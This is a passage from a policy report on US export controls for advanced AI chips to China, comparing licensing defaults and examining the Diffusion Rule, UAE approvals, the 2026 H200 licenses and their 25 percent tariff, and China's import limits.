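| License exception | The seller, to itself | The seller decides whether it qualifies, and applies for a license if it doesn't | The same for everyone who uses the exception |
| Validated end-user | The buyer, once, before any sale | One agency's objection keeps the buyer off the list | BIS sets them for each buyer |
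| Presumption of approval | Officials who want to refuse | Doubts favor the seller, and a department that objects has to appeal | BIS sets them for each license |
| Case-by-case review | Neither side by default | Doubts tend to cause delay | BIS sets them for each license |
| Presumption of denial | The seller | Doubts favor refusal, and a department that wants the sale has to appeal | BIS sets them for each license, if it grants one |
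| Prohibition | Nobody, because BIS takes no applications | Only a new rule or law can allow the sale | None |

Presumption of approval, case-by-case review and presumption of denial all follow the same procedure, including deadlines, committees and appeals. They differ in the outcome when nobody makes a convincing argument. Under any of them, BIS can limit the quantity, forbid resale, require regular reports or allow delivery only in stages. Agencies that disagree can easily compromise on such conditions, but the conditions protect US technology only if somebody later checks compliance.

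Licenses and license exceptions both create a paper trail. Exporters must keep records for five years when they use an exception, as BIS notes in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). But a license also lets the government see the sale before it happens.

### An order for 10,000 H200s

Suppose a US distributor wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company that runs a shopping app and a chatbot. At about $30,000 each, the chips would sell for about $300 million. They would give the company 158 million TPP, 13 times the November 2026 rule's threshold for rented computing power. The founders own 70 percent of the company. The other 30 percent belongs to an investment partnership that will not name its backers, who could be ordinary savers or include a supplier to the Chinese army.

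If the sale needs no license, the distributor ships the chips. It is not allowed to ignore warning signs, but an unnamed minority investor is weak evidence of military use. Even the shelved rule on subsidiaries would not have applied, because it covered only companies at least half owned by a listed one. The chips would probably also ship under a license exception. If BIS had written an ownership condition into the exception, the distributor would decide for itself whether the buyer met it, and BIS might learn of a mistake years later from the records.

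Under validated end-user status, the order could go ahead only if the company had already passed BIS's vetting, which is unlikely with a third of its ownership hidden. Whether this option is looser or stricter than a presumption of approval therefore depends on the buyer. A vetted buyer can order more easily than under any kind of license, but a buyer concealing information would do better under a presumption of approval.

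Under a presumption of approval, the order would probably go through. Officials could ask who the backers are, and the time spent waiting for an answer would not count toward the ninety-day limit. But if the partnership kept refusing to say, the Defense Department could oppose the $300 million sale only on suspicion. The likely result is a license with conditions, perhaps allowing 2,000 chips now and the rest once the company names its investors.

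Under case-by-case review, the application would most likely stay pending, because no default forces a decision and a cautious official can keep asking questions. Under a presumption of denial, BIS would refuse the license, and most sellers would not bother to apply.

Presumptive approval and case-by-case review lead to different results here only because nobody finds out who the backers are. Under either policy, officials would probably approve the sale if they learned that the backers were ordinary savers and refuse it if they learned that one was an army supplier. The default decides the cases in which the government doesn't know enough, so it matters more when the government knows less.

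BIS could limit the presumption of approval to applications with complete ownership records. Its November 2026 rule has a similar provision, which requires exporters to find out whether Chinese companies own or control a foreign data center's customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly, as a presumption that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Under the proposed limit, the order for 10,000 H200s would get case-by-case review until the partnership named its backers.

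### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made presumptive approval the normal way to sell large numbers of chips to most of the world. It placed almost no restrictions on eighteen close US partners and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. For the large group of countries in between, it created a program of validated data centers, which the Congressional Research Service describes as operating under a presumption of approval.

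The rule combined this default with limits on quantity. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) explains that each country in the middle group could receive up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards and kept most of their advanced chips in the United States. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group and no more than 7 percent in any one of its countries.

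Caps address a weakness of presumptive approval, under which officials judge each sale separately. An order for 10,000 H200s would barely reduce the US lead in computing power, so an official would struggle to justify a refusal on those grounds, but three hundred such orders would reduce the lead a great deal. Under the Diffusion Rule's caps, one order of that size would have used up a fifth of a country's three-year allowance, and officials could have refused later orders because the country had reached its limit.

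The weak point was an exception for small orders. A company in the middle group could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, with no limit on a country's total under the exception. Smugglers can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress. Thirty shell companies could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year cap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to lower the exception to about 300 chips at first.

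The rule was unpopular with US companies and with the countries in the middle group. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that it signaled to 120 countries that they might not be able to count on the United States for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Many countries in the middle group would have had a good chance of getting the chips they wanted, but they objected to having ceilings when their neighbors had none.

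The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and set case-by-case review for the new licenses that cover data centers with Chinese customers.

The Diffusion Rule is a useful design because it combines presumptive approval with vetting and a limit on the total quantity. It provides no evidence of how quickly BIS would have approved data centers or how many chips would have been diverted from them. It is also a poor precedent for China, because it applied presumptive approval to countries from which chips might be diverted to China and kept the presumption of denial for China itself.

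### Licenses for Huawei and SMIC

Putting a company on the Entity List usually implies that BIS will refuse licenses for exports to it, but BIS has approved large sales to listed companies. From November 2020 to April 2021, it reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, according to a Congressional Research Service report. The same report puts licenses for listed companies in the first three months of 2022 at more than $25 billion, though the title of the congressional press release it cites gives the figure as $23 billion.

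BIS could grant these approvals because it had aimed its restrictions at part of each company's business. For SMIC, it restricted technology for making chips below 10 nanometers, and for Huawei it restricted 5G but not 4G. Suppliers of products outside those areas had a good chance of getting a license. However, a company can move engineers and money from one product to another, which makes this otherwise reasonable distinction harder to maintain.

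The totals do not measure what Huawei and SMIC received, because a license permits a sale without requiring it. Nvidia's licensed sales to China, for example, so far amount to perhaps a tenth of the H200-class chips that BIS approved. The Huawei and SMIC approvals also covered many kinds of goods and came before BIS created the advanced AI chip category in October 2022. They are evidence that a strict official policy can coexist with routine approval, but they do not test a presumption of approval.

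BIS has since become much stricter with listed companies. It granted them only 16 new licenses from the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The same law, ECRA, applied in both periods. The instructions officials receive from their superiors seem to matter at least as much as the written default, so a company that plans production around a presumption of approval still depends on who runs BIS next year.

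Advance approval can also outlast the reasons for it. BIS created the validated end-user program in 2007 to let exporters ship listed goods to vetted buyers in China without individual licenses. BIS kept one of those buyers, AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking machines, in the program until December 2024, more than two years after it began restricting China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment.

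### The Gulf approvals

The United Arab Emirates has had a presumption of approval for advanced chips since October 2023, but its buyers still waited a long time for licenses. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, while both sides grew frustrated with the wait. Officials also tried and failed to reach a wider agreement with the Emirati government. The presumption of approval gave officials little reason to hurry when they wanted something in return for the chips.

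The Trump administration made such bargaining its general approach. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it planned to negotiate chip exports country by country, according to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Hours later, Nvidia and AMD announced large deals to supply Saudi Arabia. That month, the United States and the Emirates also agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the Emirati government and certain companies get access to chips in return for matching Emirati investment in US data centers and related infrastructure.

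BIS put the Emirates' new status into its rules in July 2026. Government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced chips without a license. Eight US companies and their subsidiaries can too. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right until April 6, 2027. After that, they must have become US companies or apply to keep it. BIS also said it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Other businesses still need a license, but they can ask BIS to add them to the approved list. BIS assesses these requests case by case and considers each business's compliance record.

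Two buyers in Abu Dhabi can therefore face very different rules. This is a sensible way to use limited staff if the approved buyers really are safer, because officials can spend their time on the others. The deadline for G42 and Core42 is also good because the companies must act to keep their status, whereas AMEC kept its status until BIS revoked it.

But the approved list came out of a negotiation, and investing in US data centers does not make a buyer less likely to leak chips. The rule is also less than five months old, too new to judge whether chips have stayed where they should. Checking would in any case be easier in the Emirates than in China. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the local authorities, and it cites the country's military partnership with the United States as a reason for the special treatment. China has no such partnership and does not give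 inspectors reliable access.

### How long licenses take

The strongest practical argument for a presumption of approval is that the current system is slow. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, and it processed nearly 20 percent fewer applications, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). Licenses for chips going to close allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

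Exporters report much longer waits than the official average. In a survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average review times of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. Only 31 exporters gave substantive answers, and companies with delayed applications were probably more likely to respond. The official average may be too low, since processing averages normally leave out pending applications, even those that have waited a year. The typical wait is probably closer to the official figure, with some applications taking far longer than the average suggests.

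Waiting for a license burdens exporters far more than the paperwork does. BIS estimates that an application takes about half an hour to submit. It expects its new rule for the Emirates to save exporters about 50 applications a year, or 25 hours and $950. BIS expects the paperwork for a license exception to take longer, an hour and a half, but exporters prefer the exception because they can ship without waiting for an answer.

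A presumption of approval would remove only some of the delay. Current and former BIS employees told NPR that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency, personally screens every license application out of fear of making a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). Kate Koren, a former BIS official now at CSIS, blamed high turnover and leaders who were unsure whether to promote exports or restrict them. The Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff, according to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The presumption would give officials a default decision, but it would speed up licensing much less if Kessler still screened every application.

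A presumption of approval doesn't ensure that licenses are issued promptly, as Nvidia's experience with the H20 shows. On July 14, 2025, the company announced that the government had assured it of licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that sales would resume. More than two weeks later, BIS had issued none, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The chips still couldn't ship, even though the administration had publicly promised approval, which goes further than presuming it.

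A firm deadline might reduce licensing delays more than a presumption of approval would. A bipartisan bill from Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa would direct BIS to decide applications within the existing 90-day limit, report more to Congress and undergo an audit of its licensing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. Congress could go further and have licenses issue automatically if BIS has not decided by day 90. That would be reasonable for routine exports to allies, but it would allow advanced chips to go to China whenever BIS lacked the staff to review an application in time.

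### When approval becomes routine

BIS already approves most license applications. In fiscal 2023 it approved 85 percent of the 37,943 it processed and denied 2 percent. It returned most of the remaining 4,900 or so without a decision, for example because information was missing. These figures cover every kind of controlled product and every destination, so they are a poor guide to how BIS would handle applications to export chips to China.

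The approval rate for those chips is much lower. BIS approved 26 percent of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell to China in the six months to May 2026, though some of the rest may have been awaiting a decision. A presumption of approval could allow the sale of up to 2.5 million more chips in a six-month period, unless officials found a reason to object to particular buyers or BIS imposed a cap.

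Critics worry that BIS has too few people to find reasons to deny a license. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, but only 54 of them took place before a licensing decision. If it processed about 30,000 applications that year, it checked the buyer in person beforehand for roughly one in 560. For the rest, it relied on documents, intelligence reports and information from the applicant.

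The staffing objection is weaker for advanced chips than for exports in general. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year for H200-class chips, a tiny part of its workload. A small team could examine each one closely, and the seller could reasonably pay for an independent audit of the buyer, since a single order can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The harder problem is that a reviewer in Washington may be unable to find out who owns a Chinese partnership or who will use a data center in Inner Mongolia, and hiring more reviewers would not solve it.

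Supporters reply that BIS can tighten the conditions if something goes wrong, which is a real advantage over removing the controls. BIS could demand better records from the next applicant, or refuse further sales to a buyer that broke its promises. The threat of being cut off works best against companies that need new chips every year, such as large internet companies, because they would lose a great deal. It works badly against an army laboratory that needs a few hundred chips once and can get them through someone else's order. Tightening the conditions also does nothing about chips that have already arrived, unless the buyer lets somebody inspect them.

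Routine approval would probably also weaken review, because officials who lose a few appeals would start objecting only to the most alarming applications. With so few objections, the license would work much like a license exception with a longer wait. The Commerce Department defended its delays in 2025 by saying it would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions. The worry about rubber-stamping is fair, though much of the backlog that followed probably had little to do with security.

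### Easier approval for more secure chips

Reserving presumptive approval for chips that are harder to misuse would also make it safer. Burga's proposal for rebuilding.tech would have used the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, each company could have bought only 200 H100-class chips a year without a license, down from 1,700. The 1,700-chip limit would have remained for chips with a new security certificate.

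To get the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that its chip can confirm its approximate location, or that the chip becomes much less useful for tasks such as training large models, especially if moved to a forbidden country. The chip might limit its usefulness by slowing its links to other chips or by requiring a renewable digital license to run at full speed. These features would also have to resist tampering or reveal it. BIS would certify each chip model once, instead of reviewing every shipment, and could withdraw the certificate if the protection failed. The chipmaker would bear the burden of proof and pay for the testing.

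The rules on encryption set a precedent in 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Large cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. The comparison is limited because good encryption protects data even when an adversary has a copy, while an adversary who has a chip can take it apart.

BIS removed the exception for small orders in November 2026 along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, so the proposal can no longer rely on it. The proposal would fit well with presumptive approval. BIS could presume approval for certified chips in Malaysia or Thailand and review uncertified chips case by case. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to develop better security, and buyers in those countries could get chips faster. BIS would still have to judge whether the security worked, and Burga concedes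 that it is short of money and staff and would need help from other agencies.

Burga rejects this approach for China because a determined government could probably defeat the protections. Beijing has its own objections. After the United States approved the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the chip's security, and officials urged companies to avoid it. Beijing may have wanted a reason to favor domestic chips, but its security objection would be much stronger if Nvidia's chips actually reported their location or slowed down on command.

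## The H200 licenses of 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China. Five weeks later BIS changed its default for such chips from refusal to case-by-case review, and by May 2026 it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 of them. These approvals are the best recent test of looser licensing, although BIS did not adopt a presumption of approval and the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. They are good evidence of how BIS handles applications but much weaker evidence of what happens to chips after they arrive.

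### The H20 in 2025

The two governments had already been through this with a weaker chip, the H20. The US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025 and granted some licenses that August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in late August that the government had published no regulation codifying the payment, according to Fortune (2025).

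By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider control a chip or take data from it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

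Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s under the August licenses. The US government's 15 percent share of that would be $9 million, so the deal brought in little money for either side.

### What the January rule requires

The January 2026 rule covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. It caps TPP at 21,000, which mainly limits how fast a chip can train models, and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, which limits how fast it can run them. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit just under the caps, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

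The volume cap would block a chip sold only in China anyway. It limits a product's exports to China and Macau to half of its US shipments, so a chip with no US shipments could not be exported there.

The cap is based on US sales from the product's launch to the date of the application, so it limits accumulated sales rather than sales per year. A company with two years of US sales could use its whole allowance at once. IAPS estimated the combined allowance for Nvidia and AMD at about 900,000 H200 equivalents in January. It expected the figure to grow by about 150,000 a quarter and then level off as American customers moved to newer chips.

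That makes the cap fairly strict for an aging chip. It would be much looser if BIS raised the performance ceilings to admit Blackwells, because China could then buy up to half as many Blackwells as American customers had ever bought. IAPS points out that no law prevents BIS from raising the ceilings.

The exporter also has to certify that sales to China will not delay US orders for any of its advanced chips, including newer models. This condition is sensible because the H200 and Blackwell chips need the same scarce memory. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", so if American customers normally wait a year for their chips, an exporter can argue that a year's wait is not a delay. The exporter must separately certify that it will not divert factory capacity from chips for US users.

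The rule calls for the buyer's security plan and a list of its remote customers, and it restricts what the buyer may do with the chips. A Chinese cloud company may not give military users remote access to the chips or to models trained on them. It also may not transfer those models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

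An application without the certifications goes back to a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the relevant claims by any method it considered appropriate, but did not commit to any particular checks.

### Which conditions anyone can check

The conditions are easiest to check before the chips leave the United States. The table's assessments draw partly on IAPS, which called the policy's guidelines tough and its enforcement weak.

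| Condition | Who could check it | How reliably |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below the performance ceilings | A US laboratory | Very, by measuring a sample |
| China gets no more than half of US sales | BIS, using sales and customs records | Fairly |
| US orders are not delayed | US customers, if they complain | Not very |
| US users do not lose factory capacity | The chip manufacturer | Hardly at all, since it has no reason to report a problem |
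| The buyer guards the chips | Inspectors, if China lets them in | Not very |
| Military users have no remote access | The Chinese buyer | Hardly at all |
| Trained models go only to approved users | The Chinese buyer | Hardly at all |

The laboratory test is the strongest check. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale, and it chooses which chips to test. It measures processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips. If BIS loses confidence in a laboratory, it can disqualify that laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

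However, nobody seriously disputes how fast an H200 is. The test would catch an exporter that shipped a better chip under the H200's name, which is worth doing, but the main worry about these sales is who will use the chips, and BIS has to rely on the buyer for that information. A Chinese cloud company could give BIS an accurate customer list in March and add an army contractor in April, and BIS could not see the change on a network inside China.

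BIS could refuse the company more chips if it found out, but IAPS doubts that this would deter a buyer that has just received a very large order.

### The 25 percent payment

Under the new policy, Nvidia and AMD owe the government 25 percent on the chips they sell to China, up from 15 percent for the H20. The licensing rule does not mention the payment, which the government collects as a tariff. The chips enter the United States from factories in Taiwan, are taxed at 25 percent of their value at the border, go to the laboratory and then leave for China. Exporters can't avoid this route, because chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

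Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the tariff will ever apply to any chip bound for a US user.

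IAPS estimates that the payment could raise at most about $6.75 billion, or 25 percent of the price of 900,000 chips at $30,000 each. That is 0.13 percent of a year's federal tax revenue. It has probably raised far less so far. Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October and less than $900 million in the quarter before, so the tariff on those chips would be roughly $800 million at most. The total could be higher if Nvidia also imported chips for testing that it then failed to sell, because the tariff is due on entry.

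The tariff makes these sales much less profitable. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, for Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75 percent. A tariff on the full price takes another $7,500, which cuts the gross profit from $22,500 to $15,000. If Nvidia can sell the same chip elsewhere, or use its memory in a Blackwell, the Chinese order is less profitable.

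### Whether the payment is legal

The Supreme Court has accepted that Section 232 authorizes tariffs, most recently in February 2026, when it ruled that a different law did not. The legal doubt about this tariff concerns its purpose. Section 232 allows a president to "adjust" imports, and the Commerce Department's investigation found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips. Taxing chips that enter the country only for testing does little to reduce that dependence. Defenders can reply that the tariff does encourage domestic production, because companies could avoid it by making the chips in the United States.

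ECRA creates a more direct problem because it provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. The government can argue that the charge is an import tariff under another law rather than a license fee. But the words "in connection with" are broad, and the government introduced the tariff and the licensing rule within two days of each other to carry out a single announcement. No court seems to have interpreted the provision.

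The Constitution also bans taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has applied this ban to taxes that directly burden exporting, including taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargo. It has allowed general taxes that exporters also pay, such as a tax on company income. The 25 percent payment is formally a tax on imports, which helps the government's case, but most of the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires them to pass through on their way to China.

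The government could argue that the payment is a user fee, which the Constitution permits if the charge roughly matches the cost of a service. The administration does not appear to have made this argument, and a percentage of the chip's value is a poor match for the cost of testing a few samples.

The constitutional objection matters most for future policy, because Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 but could not authorize an export tax. The 15 percent deal was probably even more vulnerable to this objection, since the government wanted a share of export revenue directly, not through an import tariff.

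Still, the courts may never decide whether the payment is legal. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders argued in a Delaware court in January 2026 that ECRA forbids the payment, but they asked only for access to company records. It is uncertain whether anyone else has the legal right to sue.

### What BIS approved

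The fullest account of the licenses comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published under ECRA on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes them as the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

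| Buyer | Approved chips |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | about 150,000 |
| DiDi | about 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | about 358,000 |

Several of the approvals were for about 75,000 chips. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s. Tencent and ByteDance each doubled that amount with approvals for about 75,000 AMD chips through subsidiaries, according to Hindustan Times. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, was approved to buy 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, more than Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers. A careful review of each buyer's needs seems unlikely to have produced that result.

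The total is also close to the estimated volume cap. AMD's chips are faster than the H200, so the approved chips add up to about 950,000 H200 equivalents. By IAPS's figures, the cap was 900,000 in January and would have passed a million by May. BIS has not explained how it got from 3.4 million to 879,868, and some applications may still have been pending. But BIS seems more likely to have rationed the chips available under the cap than to have judged each buyer separately.

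Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies with alleged military ties. Tencent had been listed since January 2025, so BIS knew about the listing when it approved chip sales to the company. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD first appeared on the 2026 list, and BIS may have approved some of their chips before they were listed. The complaint that BIS ignored the Pentagon is therefore strongest for Tencent, which accounts for more than half of the 272,000 chips the four companies could buy.

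Mast, the committee's chair, was even more worried about two much less familiar names in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. He called them "fake companies" that serve as fronts for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, and ownership ties to companies under US sanctions. It is unclear whether BIS approved any sales through them.

Nvidia responded that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The Commerce Department said its January rule had added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused BIS of failing to enforce its own rules.

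Nvidia has a point about volumes, since BIS approved only about a quarter of what companies asked for. Its point about conditions is weaker, because BIS can't check the strictest ones.

BIS kept approving buyers after May. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the newest approved buyers included a unit of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping US technology to Iran.

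### China's limits on imports

Even with a US license, a Chinese company needs its own government's permission to import H200s. In January 2026, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import a total of more than 400,000, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. One person familiar with the conditions said they were so restrictive that companies were not going ahead with purchases.

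By mid-May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but none had received a chip. A source told Reuters that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which was partly prompted by a change on the American side. Beijing also reportedly feared that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the US, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. If so, routing the chips through the US to collect the 25 percent may have reduced Nvidia's sales.

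China let in the first sizable shipments in the summer. Its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, and regulators wanted them to keep most of their remaining allowances outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

Hong Kong doesn't have enough data center capacity to run 500,000 H200s. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so that many chips would need about 625 megawatts. The territory's 47 data centers have about 581 megawatts in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A group of new data centers there will not open until 2029, so for now an instruction to keep the chips in Hong Kong nearly amounts to a ban on using them.

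Beijing seems to want only enough American chips to train leading models. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should put Chinese chips first for inference. That would give Huawei and its Chinese rivals the larger and steadier part of the market, inference, while easing their worst shortage, which is in training chips. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed is genuine, the company's founder tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for training and got 16,000.

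### What arrived

The committee's records list the approved orders as "not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July puts them at less than 1 percent of data-center revenue. At $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips. The company also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need.

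Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or about 80,000 chips. On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier, and an analyst quoted by CBS News thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The tariff and the memory shortage would also have made the decision easier.

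Later in November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested by exporters, December to May | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS by May 11 | 879,868 |
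| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia under license through October | 80,000 to 110,000 |
| Reported deliveries to large mainland companies | about 10,000 each to several companies |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would bring in $18 billion, several times the company's licensed sales. If they had all gone through the required US testing, the tariff would have been about $4.5 billion. Nvidia may still own most of the chips, in which case it would not have recorded revenue on them. The Financial Times had reported in the summer that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s built mainly for Chinese customers. The estimate could also be wrong, or some of the chips could have reached Hong Kong outside the licensing program.

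US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already left US control, even though Beijing has not let it into the mainland. The license conditions on physical security and remote users are written for chips in the buyer's data center and offer much less protection for a stockpile a short drive from the mainland.

### Revenue, security and the paper trail

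The licenses earned Nvidia little. After the tariff, its gross profit on the $2.4 billion of sales was probably about $1.2 billion, or 1.5 percent of that quarter's operating profit. The earlier charge for unwanted stock offset a third of that gross profit. Products that need no license may be worth far more. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Those are orders rather than deliveries, and Beijing could block these cards too.

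Chinese companies would have paid for more H200s. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Nvidia could not raise its own price even enough to cover the tariff, so most of the extra money went to intermediaries. Looser US licensing does not bring that money to US companies as long as Beijing limits who may import the chips.

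Few licensed chips reached the mainland, mainly because Beijing kept them out. BIS licenses normally last four years, so unless BIS revokes these, the chips could enter China during that time whenever Beijing allows it and Nvidia is willing to ship. The policy is therefore a weak safeguard, because it protects US technology only as long as the Chinese government refuses to buy it.

The approved channel also did not keep H200s from buyers tied to the military. According to Reuters, a US-blacklisted Chinese university closely linked to the country's army bought some in October. The chips could have come from smugglers or from a licensed shipment. Tracing them would be a basic test of whether the license conditions work.

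The license requirement helped oversight the most. Because sellers had to apply, Congress could find out who wanted the chips, how many BIS had approved and which intermediaries Nvidia planned to use. No published regulation set out the payment in the 2025 H20 deal, so outsiders had much less to examine.

But an application process can also let the applicant influence the rules. In January, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the H200 terms that he had met with Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast". According to a committee summary of Teter's testimony, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Kessler sent Teter the proposed conditions. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and at Kessler's request, Teter presented their views on a call with US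 agencies. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and the buyers would know which conditions they could meet, but the conditions were supposed to restrain those same buyers' use of the chips. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of their edits.

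## Stronger enforcement of existing controls

Enforcement means getting sellers and buyers to follow existing rules, whereas a stricter rule changes what they may lawfully do. For example, the November 2026 rule on rented computing power is a new restriction, while an investigation into chips that went missing earlier enforces older rules. Adding a company to the Entity List combines the two, since it places a new restriction on one buyer, usually because officials suspect it of breaking an existing rule.

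The case for this option depends on how many chips get past the current rules and how many of them better enforcement could stop.

### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

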